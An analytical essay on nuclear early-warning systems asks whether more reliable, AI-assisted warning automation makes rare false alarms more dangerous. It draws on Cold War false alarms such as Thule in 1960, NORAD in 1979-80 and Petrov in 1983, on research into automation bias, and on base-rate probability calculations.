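# Whether more reliable warning automation makes rare false alarms more dangerous

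## The argument and the view against it

A nuclear early-warning system is the network of satellites, radars, computers and crews that a government uses to detect incoming nuclear missiles. Such systems sometimes report attacks that are not happening. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) describe two American cases in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study requested by the US Congress. In 1979 human error put a test scenario simulating a Soviet attack into the missile warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip made the system display an attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of five American missiles. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

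Petrov had grounds to distrust the equipment. Some analysts conclude from this that if a warning system were good enough to earn its operators' full trust, perhaps by using artificial intelligence, it would raise fewer false alarms, but operators would be more likely to believe them. Others reply that a system with fewer errors is safer. The two sides disagree about what people do in the minutes after a warning appears.

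### From sensor to president

Public documents describe the American warning chain in some detail. Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026) examines a partly redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters that directs American nuclear forces. Some procedures and equipment may have changed since 2011, though Hayes judges that the basic design still applies.

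Detection begins when satellites with infrared sensors pick up the heat of a missile's engine. Operators and software have to tell that heat apart from aurora, solar glare and interference. In the next step, discrimination, they use the launch point and direction of flight to work out whether the missile threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. They then notify the command centers by computer link or by voice.

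At this stage human analysts estimate the size of the apparent attack and ask whether it makes sense given the international situation. They also need independent confirmation from a second sensor that works on a different physical principle. Chambers and colleagues explain that an infrared satellite's signal does not count as a viable threat until another kind of sensor, such as a radar, supports it. Officers then hold a conference to assess the threat, and the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defense command, judges whether North America is under attack.

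Most events never reach the later stages of review. Hayes cites figures from the 1980s, when operators held routine missile display conferences more than twice as often as in the late 1970s, and conferences to evaluate possible threats four times as often. Only six of these events led to a threat assessment conference.

If the officers conclude that a serious attack is under way, the president joins a call with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers, and the head of Strategic Command sets out the options for retaliation. The president alone decides, and no one can reverse the order afterwards. Missiles from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Detection, assessment and the launch itself use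 up much of this time, and analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and choose. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis puts it at two to three minutes at best.

This deadline applies only if the president wants to fire the land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them in their silos. The president can also wait, because submarines on patrol would survive an attack and could retaliate later. Chambers and colleagues stress that launching is never the default. They think the pressure to launch early would be high only if an adversary seemed to be destroying most of the American arsenal or the command system. But a false alarm could look like such an attack, and a president could do little to check it in a few minutes, so analysts and duty officers have to do most of the questioning of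 a warning earlier.

### Errors by machines and by people

A *false alarm* here is a warning of an attack that is not happening, and a *missed attack* is a real attack that produces no warning. With a given set of sensors, making the system quicker to report launches reduces missed attacks but causes more false alarms. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in a region, US commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false alarms, because a soldier loses little by taking shelter unnecessarily. But for an attack on the United States, the 2011 instruction requires warning to be "unambiguous".

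The argument depends on two quantities. The *false-alarm rate* is the number of false alarms per year that reach people who could act on them. If an analyst dismisses a flash of sunlight at the first console, for example, it does not count toward the rate for presidents. The *acted-on share* is the fraction of false alarms that people act on as if the attack were real.

Psychologists describe two ways people fail to catch a machine's mistakes. *Automation bias* is following a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence oneself. An officer who passes on a launch report without looking at the radar, because the computer has already declared an attack, shows this bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it can lead people to overlook problems the machine has not flagged as well as to act on its wrong advice. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less often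 than its possible failures warrant, as when a crew stops testing a computer that has worked well for years. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, reports that complacency appears when people have several jobs at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

### The argument in five steps

The case against trusted automation runs as follows:

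1. Officers who received false alarms doubted them.
2. They doubted them partly because the warning systems were new or had a record of faults.
3. A reliable system takes away that reason for doubt.
4. Even a reliable system will raise some false alarms.
5. People will therefore act on a larger share of its false alarms.

Nina Miller made the central argument in 2021 on the blog of the journal *International Affairs*, writing that Petrov might not have hesitated if the Soviet system had been reliable and vetted. Two policy institutes have published similar arguments but differ slightly on where the danger lies.

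In *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, Kania (2018, republished by the Stanley Center) points out that another officer on duty that night might have trusted the system and reported an attack. Kania adds that an officer today might be less willing to question the machine, since people are growing used to relying on algorithms in daily life. This kind of trust comes from habit, and people would place it in a poor system as easily as in a good one, so Kania's worry does not depend on how reliable the system is.

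At Chatham House, Messmer (2025) notes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that Petrov knew the system was new and relatively untested. Most current AI is built on neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from data. Messmer adds that it is hard to reconstruct how a neural network reached its conclusion, and that operators may lack the time or information to challenge it. An officer in that position could suspect that a warning is false but be unable to point to a specific error.

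Miller's version is the one that treats reliability itself as the problem, and it depends heavily on the word "partly" in the second step. Petrov also thought that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. Better equipment would not have removed that reason for doubt, which concerned American strategy rather than the quality of Soviet satellites. The more an officer's doubt rests on such outside knowledge, the less a reliable machine reduces it.

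The third step has some general support. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) summarizes research in which people were slow to trust information from a machine but, once they believed it worked, surrendered their own judgment more readily, even when they had evidence that the machine might be wrong. But it also reports that people who see an algorithm make a mistake lose confidence in it faster than they would in a human who made one. Frequent errors would therefore keep a crew wary, though they would also have drawbacks. If a system errs once in ten years, most of the people who serve on it may never see it err, and they would have only its good record to judge it by.

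The fourth step is hard to dispute. According to the 2011 instruction, cited by Hayes, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Little data exists from real nuclear crises, so developers would have to train an AI system largely on other material, and Messmer expects that such a system could misread signals in an actual crisis. Horowitz and colleagues describe how an adversary can also construct inputs that a neural network misidentifies with high confidence. The false alarms that got through a very good system might be unusually convincing, because the system would already have screened out the crude errors that officers find easy to dismiss.

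### The opposing view

A more reliable system produces fewer false alarms, and so fewer occasions on which a tired or frightened person might make a terrible mistake by believing one. Distrust of the equipment is a bad substitute for reliability, because it depends on who is on duty and because an officer who discounts the machine's false warnings will discount its true ones too. On this view, Kania's remark that another officer might have reported an attack in 1983 is a reason to want better satellites. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), which sets out the case for and against automation in nuclear forces, reports the optimists' expectation that AI could reduce false alarms and missed attacks at the same time.

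Defenders of this view can also question Miller's thought experiment, which keeps the false alarm and changes only the officer's opinion of the machine. The Soviet system raised that alarm because it misclassified sunlight and clouds as missiles. A reliable, vetted system might not have made that error, in which case Petrov would have had no alarm to assess.

The American record is also somewhat reassuring. Chambers and colleagues report that officials correctly identified every past false missile warning in the United States before it led to a presidential decision about using nuclear weapons. They credit several checks in the warning process, including human analysis and independent confirmation, none of which depends on distrusting the computers. But the people who carried out those checks knew their equipment had failed before, so we can't tell from the record how much of their success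 came from the procedures and how much from their wariness.

### Two claims about danger

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two claims. The first is that each false alarm becomes more dangerous as trust grows, because people are more likely to act on it. The second is that the total danger rises, meaning that people act on more false alarms per year than before. The five steps, if they hold, establish only the first claim, because the total depends on how often false alarms occur as well as on the share of them that people act on.

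Each false alarm can become more dangerous while the total danger from false alarms falls, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that an old system raises ten false alarms in a decade and people act on one in a hundred of them. Its replacement raises one false alarm in a decade, and people act on one in twenty. Each false alarm is now five times as likely to lead to action, but the expected number of mistaken actions per decade falls from 0.1 to 0.05. If people instead acted on one in five of the new system's false alarms, the expected number would be 0.2, double that of the old system, and false alarms would be more dangerous both individually and in total.

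This is why Horowitz and colleagues can consistently warn that people may surrender their judgment to a machine in a crisis and also hold that automation, used properly, can reduce accidents and give leaders more time. The warning is about how people treat an error once it has occurred, while the hope is partly about how often errors occur. Showing only that operators trust reliable machines too much, or only that a new system makes fewer errors, does not establish whether automation makes war more or less likely.

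Acting on a warning also means different things at different points in the chain of command. Petrov had to decide whether to report an attack, and his superiors would still have had to decide what to do about the report. If one officer wrongly trusts a false alarm, the next person may still stop it. That protection weakens if the duty officer, the general and the president all rely on the same software and trust it because they have heard it is almost never wrong, since their decisions are then not separate checks.

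### AI in missile warning in 2026

The American military is already looking for the kind of software the argument concerns. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has asked companies for AI-based tools that combine satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. Responses to the request, titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, are due by September 24, 2026. The tools should display results within five seconds of receiving data, and ideally within two. Their alerts would carry confidence scores and could go to human analysts or feed automated workflows.

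Peck's *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) presents the project as an aid to missile defense, where crews must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) connects it to nuclear early warning, though the request does not specify whether the software would be used for that purpose. Agahi also describes machine-learning software aimed more directly at false alarms, which the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile. If it works, operators would see fewer false missile tracks, as people who hold the opposing view predict.

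The confidence scores are less certain to help. The Soviet system in 1983 also graded its own report, and Petrov recalled that it gave the strike the "highest" confidence. Scores help an officer only if reports are correct about as often as their scores imply. Combining the data could also weaken independent confirmation, which works because people can compare an infrared report with a radar report. If software merges the two before anyone sees them, the officer receives a single verdict and may not notice that one sensor disagreed. The Defense Innovation Unit does require the software to show its reasoning and the origin of its data, which would let an analyst separate the two reports again if there were time.

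## Why Cold War officers doubted their alarms

The case against trusted automation rests partly on the historical assumption that officers dismissed false alarms in part because they knew their equipment was new or faulty. Most of the systems behind the famous alarms were new or faulty, but an officer with poor equipment can still reject a warning for another reason, such as a second radar that shows nothing. To judge whether more reliable equipment would have removed an officer's reason for doubt, one can ask whether that reason would still have applied if the same equipment had worked perfectly for twenty years.

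### The moon over Greenland, 1960

In 1960 the United States was building the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, or BMEWS, a chain of large radars facing the Soviet Union across the Arctic. The radar at Thule in Greenland had only just started work when, on October 5, it sent NORAD signals that indicated a massive Soviet attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the certainty attached to the warning as 99.9 percent. The radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon, which nobody had considered when designing the system. Scientists found a fix within weeks, but the next spring the Pentagon's research and engineering office described the network as only partially operational (DDR&E, 1961).

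The best-known story about the decision comes from a popular retelling, Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*. In it, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's deputy commander, asked the intelligence chief where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, and Slemon reasoned that the Soviets would not launch a massive strike on their own leader. Wright notes that in some accounts the people in charge calmly checked the system and recognized the error, while others describe a "sense of panic".

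None of these accounts gives the radar's newness as the reason for doubt. Its newness may have contributed, since the crew had no history of correct warnings to rely on. But Khrushchev's visit to New York, which coincided with the alarm by luck, would have been just as good a reason to doubt a radar with a long and perfect record.

The 99.9 percent figure meant very little, because the radar had just started work and had no history from which anyone could have calculated it. The figure could reflect only the kinds of error that the designers had anticipated, which did not include radar echoes from the moon.

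### NORAD's computers in 1979

By the late 1970s infrared satellites had joined the radars, and a computer system called 427M processed their data at NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, reports that the system should have been ready in 1976, but by 1981 NORAD did not expect it to reach its initial operating standard until that November. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told NORAD to use a standard military computer with too little capacity for the work, so NORAD had to put off 49 missile-warning requirements. According to GAO, the Air Force accepted the "deficient" system anyway in September 1979. Officers therefore had good reason to distrust their computers that fall.

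But the first serious alarm of the fall came from a radar. At 4 a.m. on October 3, the Pentagon's command center put William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, on a conference call. A radar on the West Coast had reported a submarine-launched missile that would land in the sea off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) describes how chilling it was to hear NORAD repeating "we have high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left. The duty officer at the Pentagon considered adding Brzezinski and the secretary of defense to the call but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

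This case fits the argument badly because NORAD vouched for its equipment and the duty officer still held back. Odom remembered that another radar had recently reported a falling space object with "high confidence", but he did not give this as the duty officer's reason.

On November 9, data simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display and looked more convincing than earlier false warnings. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that operators saw what looked like an all-out attack on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles. They could not immediately tell that it was false, and they started the procedures for a mass raid. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

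Within a minute of the alarm, officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that NORAD's display did not match their own data. Both places received data directly from some of the sensors that also fed NORAD. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches, though both were working normally. This account comes from a report by Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, to President Jimmy Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that officers had judged the warning spurious in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's assessment.

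Brown credited the separate data paths and the good judgment of the people involved. He did not suggest that anyone dismissed the display because 427M had a poor reputation. Satellites showing no launches would have been evidence against a mass attack however reliable the computer had been. But officers still had to decide which source to believe, and if they had trusted the computer completely, they might have wondered whether the satellites had failed. The sources don't record how much the computer's reputation affected that choice.

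It is also uncertain whether everyone was skeptical. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a summary of a newspaper report, says Defense Department officials described the alert as "taken skeptically" and not urgent enough to bring to top officials. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) cites a different account in the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House staff member. Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive places this on November 9, though others dispute the date.

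If the story is roughly right, the doubts of the people at the consoles took several minutes to reach Brzezinski, the adviser who was about to wake the president. He had only the reported number of missiles to go on and could not see the radar displays, which showed no attack. Whatever he thought of NORAD's computers, he believed the report.

### The faulty chip of 1980

NORAD never found out exactly what had gone wrong in November. After four months of tests, Hartinger (1980), the general in charge of NORAD, reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two similar errors in the meantime, on March 5 and 6, when simulated data passed into the system as real. Staff recognized the mistake quickly both times. The second time, they had notified all the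 participants 72 hours ahead and kept a telephone line open between them.

The June alarms had a different cause, a faulty chip. NORAD continually sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, so a command post might see 2 missiles, or 200, or 2,020. NORAD's own screens received their information by another route and showed nothing unusual.

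The longest of these alarms began at about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, then more 18 seconds later. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC still sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and a little later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

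Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated for the Senate Armed Services Committee, report in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that staff at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Air Force personnel gave three reasons: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers on the display did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce, and the displays at different command posts showed very different things. Budura's NORAD summary, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), found the same disagreement between displays in a six-second alarm on May 28. Brown's memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), also says that because the sensors had detected no missiles, the officers were aware "from the beginning" that the alarm was probably false.

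These reasons all came from the alarm itself and the sensors around it, so an officer who had never seen the computers fail could have given them.

The machine's record clearly did affect the response on June 6. NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration as on June 3 to try to reproduce the fault, and the false missiles appeared again at SAC and the Pentagon. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays. SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false display, compared with 33 minutes on June 3.

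Yet SAC's crews started their engines on June 6 as well. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers at any indication of an attack, and Brown told Carter that SAC did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous, so that the aircraft could escape if the attack was real. On June 3, the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference triggered preparations to launch the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was under way.

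People can therefore act on an alarm they do not believe if the rules tell them to. An officer's trust in the machine made little difference to these early, reversible steps. After June, the Air Force changed the rules so that, under most conditions, SAC's duty officer would first compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors, which gave the officer's judgment a larger part in the decision.

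Officials disagreed about how serious the false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war, because people had correctly evaluated the errors at every step. GAO said in its 1981 audit that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis, and it later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

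### Whether routine errors taught doubt

The famous alarms were a small part of what warning crews dealt with. Whenever a sensor picked up something that needed explaining, the command posts held a missile display conference, the lowest of three levels. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers. A missile attack conference would bring in the president. Hart and Goldwater give these figures for 1979 and the first half of 1980:

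| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Routine conferences rose from about four a day in 1979 to about twelve a day in early 1980. Conferences on possible threats rose from one every five days to one every two or three. Three of the four threat assessment conferences concerned the alarms of October 3, November 9 and June 3. The other followed a Soviet training exercise on March 15, 1980, when one of four real missiles seemed at first to be on a path that could reach North America. GAO lists June 6 as a fifth, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that the alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference.

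Crews at the warning centers dealt with a possible threat every few days. Reports of these threats reached senior officers two or three times a year, but never formally reached the president.

Hart and Goldwater explain that all 3,703 routine conferences came from sensors picking up real physical events or from changes to the sensors themselves. Failures of computers and communications equipment were much rarer. NORAD's spokesmen thought they happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of them before June 1980.

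So crews mainly learned from their daily work that a detection usually has an innocent explanation. They could learn this even when the sensors worked as intended, so it was not the same as learning that the computer was unreliable. A better system might still keep crews from learning it, because if software explained most harmless detections before anyone saw them, crews would have fewer to practice on.

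The evidence that crews became more skeptical over time is thin. The National Security Archive suggests that NORAD had learned something from the false alarm of November 1979, since it launched no fighters in June 1980. A simpler explanation is that NORAD's own screens showed an attack in November but not in June.

Frequent errors also worried the officials in charge, and their reasons favor more reliable equipment. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote in November 1979 that such false alerts were not rare and that a "complacency about handling them" disturbed him. He meant that officials had grown too relaxed about false alarms, not that they checked an automated system too seldom. Brown told Carter that the June alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored.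 Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion in the command posts even after everyone had agreed that the June 3 data were wrong, and they asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began during the confusion.

### Petrov's reasons in 1983

Stanislav Petrov had no such routine to learn from. He later said that the alarm of September 26, 1983 was the first he had faced outside exercises, and as far as he knew the last. His doubts must have come from elsewhere, and over the years he gave several reasons for them.

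The Soviet satellite network, called Oko ("Eye"), was new. Its first satellite went up in 1972, the network began working as a whole in 1978, and the military placed it on combat duty only in 1982. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the satellites looked toward the edge of the Earth so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and sunlight reflected from clouds or snow would be less likely to cause a false alarm. That night, a rare alignment of the sun, high clouds and the satellites' orbit produced the kind of error the designers had tried to prevent. The computers reported one launch from the United States, and then four more.

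The political situation in 1983 gave Petrov no reason to doubt the alarm. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on September 1, and Soviet leaders seriously feared a surprise attack. An American attack seemed possible, whereas a Soviet attack had seemed absurd in 1960 because Khrushchev was visiting New York.

Petrov doubted the alarm partly because it reported so few missiles, when his training had taught him to expect a massive first strike. He also cited the ground radars, which had picked up nothing even after several minutes. David Hoffman reported in the *Washington Post* in 1999 that Soviet radars could not see beyond the horizon. Missiles coming from the United States would have stayed out of their view for part of the flight, so the lack of radar detections was weak evidence of a false alarm at first and became stronger as the minutes passed. How much it influenced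 Petrov depends on when he made up his mind. In some accounts he treated the first report as a computer error almost immediately, while in others he waited for a confirmation that never came.

Petrov also had a technical reason for doubt. The report had passed through thirty layers of verification, and he thought it had done so too quickly. Few people would have noticed this, but Petrov was an engineer who had joined the organization overseeing the new warning system in the early 1970s, and after he left the military he went to work for the institute that had developed it. This kind of knowledge is different from distrust, because someone who knew a very reliable system equally well could also have noticed that a particular report was odd.

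Finally, Petrov said that the system was new and that he did not yet fully trust it. This is the only one of his reasons that a long record of success would have removed, and Nina Miller's version of the argument depends on it.

In the usual story, Petrov judged the alarm false, but he sounded less certain in a 2013 interview, where he said that he was never sure at the time. He credited his civilian training and said that his colleagues, professional soldiers with purely military training, would have followed instructions and reported a launch if they had been on duty. Those colleagues worked with the same unproven satellites, so if he was right about them, knowing that a system is new is not enough to make an officer doubt it. He was guessing about other people thirty years later, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the officer's background mattered as well as the system's record.

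Accounts also differ on whether Petrov called his superiors to say the alarm was false or did not pass it on. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defense units, was the first to hear Petrov's report of the incident and to make it public. It is also unclear what would have happened if Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, believed that Soviet leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, counts at least three further layers of assessment above Petrov's command center and thinks the Soviet Union would have launched only after nuclear explosions on its own territory.

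### An older network in 1995

The alarm of January 25, 1995 seems at first to support the argument. Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. Its flight resembled that of a submarine-launched Trident missile, but it was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the radar crews had not received the notice. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had for the first time used his nuclear briefcase, which links the Russian president to the military command.

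By then the satellites had been on combat duty for more than a decade and the radars for longer, so nobody could dismiss the network as new. The alert went further up the chain of command than in 1983. An advocate of Miller's view might say this was because people had had time to come to trust the system.

But the two alarms differed in other ways. In 1995 there was a real rocket, so crews looking for a malfunction would have found none. The small number of missiles, which had helped Petrov doubt his alarm, was also a weaker reason for doubt in 1995, because an attacker could explode a single submarine-launched warhead high above Russia to blind its radars before a larger strike. The alarm ended when the rocket's path showed that it was not heading for Russia, and analysts still disagree about how seriously Russian commanders had taken it. Age is also a poor measure of reliability, since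 an old network can be worn out.

### How much of the doubt came from distrust

The equipment's known unreliability seems to have been a real but secondary reason for doubt in these cases. Petrov named it as one of several reasons, and on June 6, 1980 it clearly helped NORAD, whose staff were looking for a fault they already knew about. For the other American alarms, participants or later accounts cite sensors that detected nothing, inconsistent displays, a missing second radar or Khrushchev's travel plans. Officers would have had all of these reasons even if they had trusted the equipment. The claim that officers doubted their alarms "partly" because of their equipment is therefore true of Petrov but not established for Thule or November 1979.

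Distrust may have had a larger effect indirectly, through the rules it led to. After the June 1980 alarms, Brown set out to strengthen the human safeguards because the computers had failed. NORAD added a display that showed its staff what they were sending to the other command posts, and SAC told its duty officers to compare sources before alerting the bombers. These rules would have protected an officer who followed them years later, even if he trusted the computers himself. If a warning system went decades without a visible error, commanders might see less reason to create such rules or keep them. This danger would develop more slowly than the one Miller describes, and the American record supports it better.

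Much of the testimony deserves some caution because people explained their doubts after they knew the alarm was false, when it was easy to remember having been skeptical. Officials also wanted to reassure the public. Brown's 1979 report ended with points to stress if Congress, the media or allies asked questions, and his June 1980 memo recommended making repairs with "a minimum of publicity". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, argues that defense officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes for deeper organizational problems. He also thinks the same alarms could have had worse results during a political crisis, or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests.

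The evidence also has a selection problem because no false alarm has ever led to a nuclear launch. Historians cannot compare alarms that officers rejected with alarms that started a war, so they cannot tell which reasons for doubt were necessary. They can also easily miss less dramatic cases, such as the false alarm of May 28, 1980, which did not become public knowledge until 2012.

Smaller reactions did vary between November 1979 and June 1980, even though the same distrusted computers were involved. In November, when NORAD's own screens showed a detailed and coherent attack, fighters and the president's command plane took off. In June, when the numbers were jumbled and NORAD's screens were clear, NORAD launched no fighters, and the president's plane taxied into position but stayed on the ground. People seem to have responded more to how convincing the attack looked than to the computers'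 reputation, although two cases are very few and staff had gained experience in between.

The table lists the reasons for doubt that participants or later accounts give for each alarm.

| Alarm | Other sensors or tracking | Strategy or politics | Oddities in the warning | Distrust of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | None recorded | Khrushchev was in New York (popular account) | None recorded | Radar was new, but no account gives this as a reason |
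| West Coast radar, October 1979 | No second radar confirmed the track | None recorded | Predicted time of impact was passing | None recorded; NORAD expressed "high confidence" |
| NORAD test data, November 1979 | Satellites and radars showed no attack | None recorded | Display conflicted with direct sensor data | Computers had known defects, but no account gives this as a reason |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | Satellites and radars showed no attack | None recorded | Numbers followed no pattern and differed between command posts | Clear on June 6, when staff were reproducing the fault |
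| Serpukhov-15, September 1983 | No radar confirmation after several minutes | Five missiles were too few for a first strike | Report passed verification too quickly | Yes, Petrov called the system new and not fully trustworthy |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Tracking showed the rocket was not heading for Russia | Unclear | None recorded | None recorded; the network was older |

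## How far an alarm should be believed when attacks are rare

The accounts of the Cold War alarms do not mention anyone calculating the chance that an attack was real. This short calculation gives officers a reason to doubt even equipment they trust, because nuclear attacks are so rare that a very good warning system will probably still raise more false alarms than true ones.

Three quantities go into the calculation. The *base rate*, *a*, is the number of real attacks per year, before anyone considers an alarm. The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that the system reports an attack when one happens. The third is the yearly false-alarm rate, *f*. Over a long period the system raises an average of *a·d* true alarms and *f* false alarms a year, so the share of its alarms that are true is:

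*a·d* / (*a·d* + *f*)

An officer who knows only that the alarm has sounded should take this share as the probability that the attack is real. The formula is a version of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability from new evidence. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied the same reasoning to devices that warn drivers of a crash. They showed that because collisions are so rare, one can still be unlikely when the alarm sounds, even if the device is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate.

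Nobody knows the true rate of nuclear attacks, so these inputs are illustrative. Suppose that attacks come once in a thousand years on average (*a* = 0.001) and that the system never misses one (*d* = 1). A noisy system that raises ten false alarms a year will produce 10,000 false alarms and one true one in a thousand years, so about one alarm in 10,000 is real. A quiet system that raises one false alarm in a century (*f* = 0.01) will produce ten false alarms and one true one over the same period, so about 91% of its alarms are still false.

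Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives the same ratio for a medical test. If one person in 1,000 has a disease and the test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, about ten healthy people test positive for every sick one, so someone who tests positive has only a 9% chance of being ill.

An alarm is more likely to be real than false only if false alarms are rarer than detected attacks. With these inputs, that means fewer than one false alarm per thousand years.

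An alarm that reaches a higher level of command is more likely to be real, because fewer false alarms get that far. In 1979 NORAD held 78 conferences on possible threats and two higher-level threat assessment conferences. If each of these counts as a false alarm and attacks come once in a thousand years, about one in 78,000 possible threats would be real, compared with about one in 2,000 of those that reached senior officers. People at higher levels therefore have good reason to take a warning more seriously, provided that the people below them checked it.

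A 9% chance of a nuclear attack is high enough to justify precautions that commanders can reverse, such as starting bombers' engines, but far too low to justify a launch, which would be a mistake ten times out of eleven.

### The same alarm during a crisis

The base rate is an average over calm and dangerous years. During a severe crisis, officials might think there was a 1% chance of an attack that week. The quiet system has about a 0.02% chance of raising a false alarm in any week, so if its alarm sounded that week, it would be about 98% likely to be real.

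| | Ordinary year, one attack expected per thousand years | Crisis week, 1% chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy system, ten false alarms a year | 0.01% likely to be real | 5% likely to be real |
| Quiet system, one false alarm a century | 9% likely to be real | 98% likely to be real |

An officer should doubt an alarm from either system in ordinary times. In the crisis, the officer should believe an alarm from the quiet system but still doubt one from the noisy system.

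The crisis example supports the case against trusted automation better than the peacetime one does. An officer who believed the quiet system's alarm that week would be reasoning correctly. If the alarm were false, the officer would still reach the wrong conclusion, and better training in probability would not help. However, the chance of a false alarm in that particular week is only about one in 5,200.

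One of the two guesses that the 98% also depends on is the 1% chance of attack, which comes from political judgment and not from the warning system. If the true chance that week were one in 10,000, the alarm would be real only about a third of the time. Officials frightened by a crisis could easily overestimate the chance of attack, and they would then overestimate the chance that the alarm is real.

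The other guess is that the false-alarm rate stays the same in a crisis. It might rise, because both sides would be moving forces and holding exercises, and commanders might set their equipment to report fainter signals. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, an alarm from the quiet system would have an 84% chance of being real. If they became a hundred times as frequent, that chance would fall to 34%. A false-alarm rate measured in peacetime may therefore be a poor guide in a crisis.

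### What a calibrated system would report

Some proposed warning software attaches a probability to each alert. Such software is well *calibrated* if, for example, events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. If both systems were calibrated and took the base rate into account, the quiet one would give its typical peacetime alarm a probability of about 9%, and the noisy one about 0.01%. An officer could trust these probabilities completely and still doubt almost every alarm, because the probabilities would be low.

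People can therefore trust a calibrated system without being credulous. The danger comes from assuming that a system that is rarely wrong is probably right when it sounds an alarm. The quiet system is wrong on only one day in about 36,500, so its crew could fairly call it almost infallible. But nearly all of its correct answers were reports that nothing was happening, and those are very little help in deciding whether to believe it when it reports an attack.

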